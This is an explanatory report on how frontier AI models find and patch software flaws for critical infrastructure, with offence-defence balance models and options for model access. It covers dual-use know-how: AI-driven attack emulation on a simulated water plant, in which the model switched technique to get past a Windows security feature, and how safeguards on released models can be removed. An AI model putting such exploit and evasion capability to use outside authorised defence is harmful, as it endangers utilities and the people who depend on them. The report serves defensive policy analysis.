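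Security companies have offered infrastructure operators free protection before, but the offer did not last. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Ping Identity offered American hospitals, water utilities and power utilities free protection, limited to four months per client. Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber firms sunset free services meant to counter Russia-linked hacking threats* (2025) found that the companies had quietly closed the programme and cleared its web page. CrowdStrike said use had subsided since the initial period of heightened threat. But the closure came to light as US officials were warning of Iranian cyberattacks after American air strikes on Iran.

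OpenAI has not announced a price or a successor programme for after its six-month programme ends. The programme can still do lasting good if utilities use it for work they need to do only once, such as finding a forgotten modem or correcting firewall rules. If a town comes to rely on a model to read its alerts at night, it will need to pay for that service from the seventh month.

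## What frontier models have done for defenders

AI companies mostly describe their defensive work by counting the flaws their models have found. That count doesn't show whether a town's water will keep running, because finding a flaw helps only if the town is protected from it before an attacker uses it. Remediation is the work of confirming a flaw, reporting it, fixing it, testing the fix and installing it. Frontier models have made finding flaws much easier, but remediation has not kept pace.

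### Finding flaws

A model searching for vulnerabilities typically gets a program's source code and a copy of the program running on an isolated computer. It looks for places where the programmer made an assumption, for instance that no message will be longer than 100 characters. It then writes an input that breaks the assumption, runs the program on that input and checks whether it crashes. If it doesn't crash, the model revises its guess or looks elsewhere in the code.

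A model can work out which unusual input would expose a flaw, while a fuzz test relies mostly on random inputs. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that some firewalls use. That flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Developers have since fixed both flaws.

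Models have quickly improved at finding vulnerabilities. Their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran an earlier competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025 that measured finding and fixing flaws together. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis, describes it as the largest competition so far for systems that do both without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, so they knew how many there were to find, which nobody knows for ordinary software.

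In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. According to the corrected figures in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 percent of the flaws and patched 25 percent.

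The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 patches for real flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches were for Java programs and none were for C, an older language common in industrial equipment. But only six of the real flaws were in C, and the teams did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but this average covers proving that a flaw exists and correctly judging a bug report as well as repairing flaws. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched between them. That overstates the normal cost of a repair, since seven teams were doing the same work. One repair probably costs between $152 and $8,300. Neither figure includes getting a maintainer (someone, often a volunteer, who looks after an open-source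 program) to accept the patch, or getting a utility to install it.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave its Mythos Preview model to about 50 organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic reported on 22 May that these organisations had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, but gave no total for how many they had confirmed or fixed.

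It does give results for some individual partners. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mozilla's result is better evidence of improved security because it counts repairs. Most copies of Firefox also update themselves, so the repairs reach users quickly.

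Anthropic has published fuller figures for its own scans of open-source software, which are separate from the partners' 10,000 flaws. For many of the findings, outside security firms reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. By 2 November, they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent. The confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The model was less reliable at rating severity. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62 percent.

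The table compares figures from 22 May with those on the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
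| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 6 percent of the reported flaws by May and 12 percent by November, so repairs were speeding up. But new reports arrived faster than maintainers patched flaws, so the backlog tripled. The comparison is rough because Anthropic removed many duplicates before the November count, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and some reports were only days old. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some reports in the backlog may not describe real flaws.

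Nobody has reviewed most of the candidates, and the backlog doesn't include them. In early October, Anthropic counted more than 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. Less than a month later, it counted almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

Anthropic (2026) admitted on 8 October that although Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities, "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It explained that finding flaws had become easier than ever, while verifying and fixing them remained difficult, as Sabin (2026) also reports in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*. Attackers can still find flaws that defenders have found but not repaired, and they will have similar models before long.

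### Where repairs get stuck

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library used in billions of devices. It let an attacker forge the certificates that computers use to check whom they are connected to, and wolfSSL's maintainers have fixed it. Suppose the gateway that protects a town's waterworks contains wolfSSL. The town is safe only after several people have done their part:

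1. A reviewer reproduces the flaw and checks that it is real and new.
2. The reviewer reports it privately to the maintainers. By convention, they have 90 days before the details become public.
3. The maintainers write a patch, or check one that a model has written, and test that it doesn't break anything else.
4. They release a new version of the library.
5. The gateway's manufacturer builds the new version into its own software, tests it and issues an update.
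6. The town learns that its gateway is affected and installs the update.

A model can do much of the work in the first three steps. To write a patch, it changes the code, then tests the change with the input that used to cause the crash and the program's ordinary tests. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview this way. But Mierczuk and colleagues found that patches by frontier models can pass the available tests without being good. Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, requires a person to approve every patch, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

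The fourth step creates a new danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the library to see what the maintainers fixed. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call a patch "a roadmap to the bug" and note that much of the real harm comes from flaws that are already public but that many owners have not yet patched. A large number of new patches could therefore protect owners who install them promptly but make slower owners less safe for a while.

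Repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. Within three weeks of Claude Security's release in 2026, businesses had used a Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own software. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The flaws businesses patched may have been less serious, so the counts are not directly comparable, but they suggest that writing patches is not the main obstacle. Nobody can order a volunteer maintainer to fix a flaw the way a company can order its staff.

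### Unreviewed reports for volunteers

Anthropic said in its May update that a flaw of high or critical severity took two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Maintainers also get reports from other people who use models. The Apache Software Foundation looks after many widely used open-source programs. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans with Mythos as specific and well reasoned, but notes that anyone can now point a capable model at a program and forward whatever it produces.

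In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends open-source maintainers the model's findings without human review. Each report explains how to reproduce the suspected flaw and, when possible, how to fix it. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, checked 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one wrong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*).

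Those results make skipping the review look reasonable. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, another encryption library, as saying that AI-generated reports were "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. Reports with a working exploit were especially useful because an engineer could check them immediately.

OSS Scanner removes a delay at Anthropic, but it doesn't give maintainers more time to check each finding, decide how urgent it is and release a fix. Anthropic also warns that the scanner may overstate a flaw's severity or be wrong about what a program is meant to protect against, and it caps its liability at $1,000, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that already keep up with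 verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed, so the service is poorly suited to the maintainers who most need help.

Maintainers don't have to publish details of an unreviewed finding within 90 days, which takes some of the pressure off them. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in model credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software, partly by patching it. These organisations can use the credits to have a model draft patches, but maintainers still have to decide whether each patch is safe, and the credits don't pay for their time.

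David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, doubts that finding more flaws changes much. "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix," he told Fortune (2026) in April, pointing out that over 99 percent of Mythos's discoveries had no patch yet. The figure was bound to be high then because Anthropic had only just begun reporting the flaws, but in November about 98 percent of all candidates still had no known patch. Lindner is right that the backlog is in patching, but that doesn't make the search pointless, since an attacker with a similar model could have found the FFmpeg and OpenBSD flaws first.

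### Why the problem is worse in a plant

The last two steps, the manufacturer updating its product and the owner installing the update, take longest for operational technology (OT), where Constantin notes that known flaws may stay open for years. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting a PLC, using a model to find five more flaws in it only adds to the owner's list of unpatched flaws.

Attackers also have easier ways into small utilities, such as the exposed controllers and weak passwords behind most of the 2026 attacks on waterworks. This suggests that weak configuration and unsupported equipment put these utilities at greater risk than undiscovered bugs do, although nobody has measured the share of attacks due to each.

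A model can also help with configuration by reading a firewall's rules and pointing out one that lets an office laptop send commands to a pump. But someone has to give it the rules, and it may miss a modem that the operators don't know about.

Code scanning still has some value for OT. Anthropic's dashboard lists a high-severity flaw in open62541, an open-source implementation of a protocol that industrial machines use to exchange data. Dragos has joined Glasswing to search for flaws in its own monitoring software, and plans to share what it learns about how well frontier models handle OT software. The company points out that most AI tools for finding flaws were built and tested on IT systems, and describes the model as a new tool for its existing work, not a substitute.

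### Rehearsing an attack on a water plant

Defenders can also learn by attacking a copy of their own system. In adversary emulation, they recreate the methods of a real attacker to see which steps their defences block and which their monitoring misses. They then change a setting and run the attack again. Preparing one such attack can take specialists weeks, so repeating it is expensive.

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tried to speed this up with Claude Sonnet 4. They connected the model to ready-made tools for acting on a computer network. A researcher could describe an attack in ordinary language, and Claude would turn the description into a sequence of actions and carry them out. The target was a detailed water treatment plant simulation that PNNL runs for CISA. When one of the tools failed to get past a Windows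 security feature, Claude switched to another known technique on its own.

Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. This is the researchers' own estimate from a proof of concept, not a measured speed-up. Even if reconstruction took two days, a utility could repeat the test after every important change to its network.

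A small town couldn't do this itself, because it has no simulated plant and rehearsing on the real one might stop the pump. A laboratory or equipment maker could help by testing common arrangements and telling every owner which settings stopped the attack. The experiment measured how quickly a model can prepare an attack, not whether any plant became harder to attack afterwards. An attacker could also use a similar system.

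### Watching for intruders and responding

A model can sort alerts from monitoring software by looking up the logs and work orders related to each alert and judging whether a person needs to see it.

How useful a model is for screening security alerts depends mostly on how many false alarms it passes on, because real intrusions are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a large utility gets 2,000 alerts a day, and only ten alerts a year come from real intruders. A model that catches 95 percent of the real ones and wrongly passes on 1 percent of the rest would send staff about 20 false alarms a day. That is far better than 2,000, but staff would still see more than 700 false alarms for every real intrusion. If they stopped paying attention to the alerts, the model's high detection rate would help little.

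Several security companies already sell products that use Claude to sort alerts. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also lists automated detection and response among the uses of Mythos Preview, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Anthropic's May update describes one success, in which an attacker broke into a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls, and Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. However, a single case of bank fraud is little evidence of how well a model would detect Volt Typhoon in a utility.

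When an intrusion is real, a model can work out which machines the intruder reached and suggest closing an account or cutting a connection. In a plant, acting on a wrong suggestion could cut operators off from a pump they need to control, so someone at the plant should approve the action first.

### The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program

Anthropic announced the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program on the day it launched OSS Scanner. The program will supply frontier models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to companies that already protect OT. Its eleven founding partners include Dragos, Nozomi Networks, Booz Allen, and the industrial equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. The partners will look for weaknesses in their customers' systems and help fix them.

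Working through suppliers is a sensible response to the bottleneck. An equipment maker can fix a product for every buyer, and a firm such as Dragos has staff who know how to work in a plant without shutting it down. With this approach, a utility also doesn't have to learn to use a frontier model on its own.

Anthropic wrote that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). It added that models can still help find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them to cut off power or make water unsafe. Both claims seem right. A model can explain why the town should replace its old PLC, but the town still has to find the money and an engineer to install the new one.

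The programme will begin with a small group of companies to learn what works. Sabin reports that it is unclear how they will test fixes without disrupting utilities, or who will pay for the computing. Testing is the harder problem, because the difficulty of doing it without disruption already leaves known flaws unfixed.

It will also be hard to tell whether the programme prevents attacks. Suppose one utility in a hundred suffers a serious break-in each year, and the programme halves the risk for 200 utilities. Those utilities would then have an average of one break-in a year instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The partners could learn more from things they can measure sooner and more often, such as how many controllers are still reachable from the internet and how many days customers take to install a patch. If they helped some utilities a year before others,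 they could also check whether the first group had improved faster.

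## The offence-defence balance: whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI models to search the same software for flaws, so whether a better model makes a waterworks safer depends on which side gains more from it. Scholars of war call this the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker.

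Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, express the balance as a ratio, D/A. D is the defender's spending, and A is the least an attacker must spend to expect a given degree of success, such as a 50 percent chance of stopping a town's pump. A higher ratio means an easier attack. If a utility spends $1 million on security and an attacker needs only $200,000, the balance at that level of spending is 5, meaning each dollar of attack offsets five dollars of defence.

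In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) objects to measuring the balance by costs alone. She compares each side's gains minus its costs, so an attack that costs more than the defence against it can still be worthwhile for a state that badly wants the result.

People also use the term to mean the extent of the damage or the incentive to attack. Lohn's later study, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), therefore focuses less on which side is ahead than on how to shift the balance towards defence. That is a sensible policy goal, but policymakers need to know what the balance depends on to choose where to intervene.

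### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance between attack and defence often changes as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border does little good, because an invader can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. Older definitions instead treated the balance as fixed, so if $3 million of attack overcame $1 million of defence, $6 million would overcome $2 million.

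They apply the same idea to zero-days. Suppose a program contains N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. Take a program with ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the attacker expects 2.5, but if each finds nine, the figure is back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More searching by both sides helps the attacker until they have each found half the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. If AI multiplies both sides' efforts, it could therefore make software less safe for some years and then much safer.

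AI will end up favouring defenders only if they can cover every weak point and if covering a weak point makes it useless to the attacker. Missile defence probably fails the first condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, so if both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many get through. An old PLC that nobody can patch fails the second, because its owner may know every flaw in it and be unable to fix any.

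### Whether the flaws run out

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) modelled how the rate of finding flaws falls as a search goes on. After searching for time t, a tester finds flaws at a rate of c/tᵏ, where c sets the initial speed and k sets how quickly the search slows down. They use a k of 3 for basic fuzzing, and at any k above 1 the total number of flaws found eventually levels off. For groups of people hunting bugs, k is about 0.4, so the total keeps growing. Twice as much searching finds about 50 percent more flaws, however many the group has already found.

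They conclude that faster searching of the first kind helps defenders, who can fix a program's flaws before releasing it. A more creative search that keeps finding new flaws may do more harm than good, because owners then have to make repairs constantly. Frontier models look more like the creative kind, since they have found flaws that people and fuzzers had missed for decades.

The 2026 blog post *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* is more hopeful. Its author guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed. Nobody had searched most of that code for flaws before, so much of what the model found was easy to spot. If the guess is right, no later model will find as many old flaws in the same programs.

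In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) takes the opposite view and considers the flaws in complex software effectively endless, at least while developers keep writing it as they do now. Both views could be right, but for different kinds of software. A small controller program that rarely changes may run out of flaws, while a browser gains new ones with each release.

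The balance also depends on how far attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model assumes that each side's discoveries are independent, and they show that more overlap would favour the defender. The blog post predicts a lot of overlap when both sides search the same code with the same model. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that attackers could find flaws that defenders miss, even when the defenders search harder, because models' outputs are partly random. Withers asks whether a stronger model finds everything a weaker one does. If it does, defenders with the best model have less to fear from attackers with an older one. Researchers could test this by running several models repeatedly on the same program and counting how many findings they share.

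### The race to install the fix

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but in practice someone still has to install a fix. The model below adds the delay before that happens, using invented numbers for illustration only.

Suppose an attacker finds a given flaw at a rate of A per year and the defender at a rate of D per year. With A = 1, the attacker takes a year on average. Once the defender has found the flaw, the fix takes T years to install. The defender finds the flaw first with probability D/(A + D). The attacker must then fail to find it while the owner is installing the fix, which has probability exp(−AT). The chance that the owner closes the flaw in time is

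D/(A + D) × exp(−AT).

| Attacker's rate (A) | Defender's rate (D) | Closed in time, 30-day fix | Closed in time, one-year fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 46% | 18% |
| 10 | 10 | 22% | nearly 0% |
| 1 | 10 | 84% | 33% |

When AI speeds up both sides tenfold, they are still equally good at finding flaws, but the owner is worse off because the attacker needs much less time while installing the fix takes as long as before. To get back to 46 percent, the owner would have to install the fix in three days.

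Speeding up only the defender helps a great deal, but mainly when the owner installs fixes quickly. Even a defender who found every flaw instantly would close only 37 percent of them in time if each fix took a year to install and A stayed at 1. Installation time matters as much as discovery time, and more when the owner is slow to install fixes.

The model overstates slow owners' chances of closing a flaw in time because it doesn't account for a published patch showing attackers where the flaw is. If publication raises the attacker's rate from 1 to 10 during the 30 days the owner takes to install the fix, the chance of closing the flaw in time falls from 46 to 22 percent. The model also covers only one flaw at a time, but real systems have many. An owner with ten unrelated flaws and an 84 percent chance of closing each in time has only a 17 percent chance of closing them all in time. On the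 other hand, the model ignores the possibility that the flaws run out. Even a slow owner would then eventually be safe, if it survived until that point.

Lohn and Jackson fitted a more detailed model to real delays, using data from before 2022. About 80 percent of vulnerabilities had a patch ready on the day they became public, but after 100 days only about half of all machines had patches for half of all vulnerabilities. They then modelled what would happen if tools let attackers write exploits instantly and vendors write patches instantly. For flaws that became public without a patch, 30 percent more computers would be exposed after 100 days than without these tools, because owners would still be slow to install the patches.

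The paper estimates that eliminating the delay in writing patches would reduce the number of exposed computers at 100 days by only about 20 percent. Installing patches five times faster would reduce it far more. The paper gives a figure of 400 percent, which is impossible for a reduction and probably means a drop to about a fifth.

Some essential services are especially slow to install fixes. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems. In the illustrative model, if attackers and defenders both find flaws at a rate of 1, a hospital that slow would close only 14 percent of flaws in time.

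### Why attackers may gain first

Guo and colleagues argue that frontier AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They point out that many defensive tools also work for attack. A model that finds flaws in a company's own software can find them in another company's, and one that explains an unfamiliar program to a repair team can explain it to an intruder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar warning about tools that detect vulnerabilities. This shows that both sides gain, but the claim that attackers gain more also requires evidence of a difference in how the two sides can use the tools.

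An AI model's mistakes do less harm to attackers than to defenders. An attacker whose AI-written exploit fails can try again or pick another target, but a utility that installs a faulty AI-written patch may stop its own pump. Attackers can therefore start using an unreliable model long before a careful utility would.

Guo and colleagues also repeat the common claim that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to stop every attack. This is true of getting into a network, but less true afterwards if the network is well monitored, because any mistake can reveal the intruder. If an intruder needs ten steps to get from an office computer to a pump, and has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed at each, the chance of reaching the pump unseen is only about 35 percent.

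In 2025, Guo and colleagues found no work on using AI to install fixes, and thought the best models could exploit flaws about as well as an ordinary practitioner. Models have since become much better at both attack and repair. The argument about installation holds up better, because a utility still has to test a patch and schedule an outage. Guo and colleagues think the advantage could shift to defenders in the long run, as AI makes it cheaper to prove software correct and defenders get new models early.

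Withers is less willing to predict which side AI will favour, writing that the advantage "is not predetermined". He thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance, because it can monitor a large network around the clock and respond as fast as an automated attack, but he identifies several developments that could reverse this.

The cost of running the best models can favour attackers. Suppose it costs $500 for a model to examine one system thoroughly. A utility with 400 systems would pay $200,000 to examine them all, while an attacker could examine ten for $5,000 and hope to find a way in. Defenders did not have this problem with older security software, which cost almost nothing to run on one more machine. Withers notes that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, but the newest models, which a well-funded attacker would use, remain expensive.

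Defenders can reduce this disadvantage if manufacturers examine each product once on behalf of all its buyers. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that defenders also benefit because one AI's discovery can quickly reach everyone who uses the affected software. Attackers have more reason to keep their discoveries secret.

Withers is also concerned about attacks that need no human operators. Sophisticated attacks on infrastructure currently take months to prepare, which makes them hard to time for a war. An AI that did the preparation in days would make them more useful to a state. It could also work inside an isolated network without contacting its operators, so defenders wouldn't see the outgoing traffic that often gives an intruder away.

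Governments can influence several of these factors. Withers recommends funding research that helps defence more than attack, clarifying when AI developers are liable for cyber harms, and improving security at AI companies. Lohn and Jackson's results suggest that the research money should go first to testing and installing patches. Better testing tools would help owners install patches sooner, while giving attackers little they don't already have.

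### Organisations that cannot keep up

These theories mostly assume that defenders respond when attacks increase. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many do not. They call these defenders trailing-edge organisations, which adopt new defences late because they lack money, staff or incentive. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the previous year.

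Wealthy organisations can be in this group too. In March 2017, the American credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used and patched most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application. Intruders got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million people. Equifax took 76 days to notice. An audit some years earlier had recommended that the company keep an accurate list of its systems, but it had not done so. Finding unknown flaws faster would not have helped, because Equifax already knew about this one and had the patch.

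Most trailing-edge organisations have escaped serious attacks so far. Murphy and Stone say this is because skilled attackers are scarce, their time is expensive and some fear arrest. AI weakens all three limits, since it can replace skilled labour and remove some of the habits that investigators use to recognise an attacker.

AI could make small utilities worth attacking by lowering the cost of an attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose criminals have a 5 percent chance of extracting a $20,000 ransom from a small utility, so an attack brings in $1,000 on average. The attack would lose money on average if it took $5,000 worth of a person's time, but it would be profitable if an AI agent could do it for $100.

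The race model gives a similar result if A is the rate at which someone finds a flaw and chooses to use it against this particular town. Suppose the defender's rate is 1 and a fix takes a year to install. If attackers have so little interest in the town that A is 0.1, the town closes the flaw in time in 82 percent of cases. If AI raises A to 1, the figure drops to 18 percent, although the town's security is no worse than before.

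Lohn and Jackson reached a similar conclusion about fraudulent email, expecting AI to change little for organisations that attackers already target often and more for those that had been too obscure to attract much effort. The blog post adds that CISA listed about 240 newly exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, while about 4,000 received the highest severity rating that year, and attributes most of the gap to attackers' lack of time. Some of the highest-rated flaws were probably of little use to attackers, so AI would close only part of the gap.

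AI can help trailing-edge organisations too. Murphy and Stone think that an AI system that continuously lists a company's machines and software would probably have found the server Equifax forgot. But each organisation has a different mix of old equipment, and somebody has to pay for the tool, connect it to that equipment and act on what it finds.

Murphy and Stone warn that owners who wait to invest until after an attack would compete with many other organisations for the same few specialists, and that modernising old systems can take years. They recommend starting with cheap steps, such as making one senior person responsible for security and measuring how long patches take to reach every machine.

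The small waterworks that attackers hit in 2026 fit this description well. The attacks show that obscurity no longer protected some small towns, even from attackers not known to have used AI.

### Why there is no single balance

AI can favour the defender at a cloud company and the attacker at a rural water utility, even if both face the same attacker. Suppose AI lets the attacker find flaws at a rate of 10 per year. The cloud company writes much of its own software, finds flaws in it at a rate of 100 per year and installs a fix in a day, so in the race model it closes a flaw in time 88 percent of the time. The utility's vendor finds flaws at a rate of 10 per year and the utility takes a year to install the fix, so its chance of closing a flaw in time is close to zero. Giving both sides a better AI model would help the company but do almost nothing for the utility.

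The utility has one advantage that the race model leaves out. Slayton argues in the Belfer Center policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that breaking into a computer is much cheaper than producing a precise physical effect. Her main example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli software that sabotaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. It probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Much of the attackers' spending went on learning how the centrifuges worked, because most of the engineers' knowledge was not stored on any computer.

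A critic writing for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, agreed that defenders' skill matters a great deal but objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. One unusual operation can't show what most attacks on infrastructure cost, and AI has since made it easier to learn how an unfamiliar plant works. But Stuxnet does support a narrower claim from Slayton's reply on ISSF, that an offence-defence balance exists only between two particular adversaries. The balance also depends on what the attacker wants to do.

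The balance can therefore differ from one attack to another, even within a single town. An attacker needs more than control of the PLC to overflow a tank that has a hard-wired float switch, however good the attacker's AI is. But locking the operators out of the same PLC may take only an internet connection and the factory password.

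## Degrees of access, from withholding a model to open release

Who gains from a better AI model depends partly on who gets to use it and on what terms. A developer whose new model can find and exploit serious flaws has roughly five options.

| Degree of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can see and stop | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | All use | Yes, unless someone steals the parameters |
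| Selected partners | Organisations the developer invites | Each partner's use, within agreed terms | Yes, one partner at a time |
| Verified users | Anyone who applies and passes checks | Each account's use | Yes, once it notices a problem |
| General release with safeguards | Any customer | Each account's use, with the riskiest requests blocked | Yes, but many businesses may depend on it by then |
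| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing | No |

Cutting off a user doesn't undo what they have already done with the model, so an attacker keeps any exploit it wrote for them.

A model that stays inside the company that developed it can still help outsiders a little, because the company's staff can use it to scan public code. But they can't check a utility's firewall or a manufacturer's private code unless the owner gives them access.

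Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026 with safeguards that block some high-risk requests about hacking and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the safeguards deliberately cautious, so the older model would also get some legitimate security work. Users can remove any such safeguards from an openly released model.

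Developers can also give people a model's results without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer a model directly, and much lower when they receive only a patch or an alert. Since August, its Claude Security scanner has used Mythos 5 in this way. Customers submit code and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they cannot ask for an exploit. A detailed description of a flaw would still help an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

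### Matching access to the defender

Differential access means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a model's security capabilities than others get. In 2025, researchers proposed a framework to help AI developers do this, with three approaches that get stricter as models get more capable.

"Promote access" suits models with modest hacking abilities, or abilities that open-weight models already match. The developer makes these models widely available and encourages defenders to use them, for example with discounts. "Manage access" suits more capable models. The developer gives trusted users abilities that the public doesn't get. "Deny by default" is for models that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. Only a few carefully vetted defenders can use these models, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments can.

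To choose an approach, the developer rates the model's hacking skills from zero (none) to six (those of a well-resourced state) and goes by the highest score. A model that scores two at one kind of task and five at another counts as a five. The developer then considers how much depends on each defender and how well that defender could use and protect the model. The framework gives priority to three kinds of defender:

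- Keystone defenders, such as cloud companies and the makers of operating systems, are both important and capable.
- Low-maturity critical actors, which include many power and water companies, are important but lack the staff or skill to use the model well.
- Force multipliers, such as independent security researchers, run nothing critical themselves but find flaws in software that others depend on. They would be among the first to lose access to a much more dangerous model, because there are many of them and they are hard to oversee.

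The framework's recommendations conflict for low-maturity critical actors such as hospitals. It gives hospitals high priority for access because people may die if their systems fail. But it also recommends giving advanced capabilities only to organisations with reasonable security, since anyone who breaks into a poorly protected hospital could use its model too. To resolve this, the framework recommends giving the model to the companies that supply and protect such organisations. A hospital's monitoring company would then warn it about a forgotten connection, without the hospital using the model itself.

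A security vendor is an easier case because it has specialists who can judge the model's output, and a single approval may protect hundreds of customers. The vendor is also a more attractive target, because an intruder who breaches it may be able to reach those customers.

The penetration tester is the hardest case. A tester hired by a utility might ask a model to write an exploit for the utility's gateway and then to avoid its monitoring, and an attacker would ask for the same things. The tester's request is legitimate because the utility has given permission, but the model can't reliably check that from the conversation. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand whom to trust and check afterwards what they did. The framework's example of partial access would let trusted researchers prove that a flaw is exploitable but not plan an attack on a named target. That works for someone studying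 a product, but not for a tester, whose job is to attack a named target.

### Project Glasswing and the suppliers it left out

Anthropic chose the first 50 or so members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Suppliers of operational technology (OT) and their trade groups soon complained that it had left them out, although hackers often attack their equipment. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* cites four people familiar with the discussions in spring 2026. One said that others did consider OT's needs, but that those who decided on access "weren't thinking in those terms". American Water, one of the largest US water utilities, was among the organisations that discussed Mythos with the White House's cybersecurity office.

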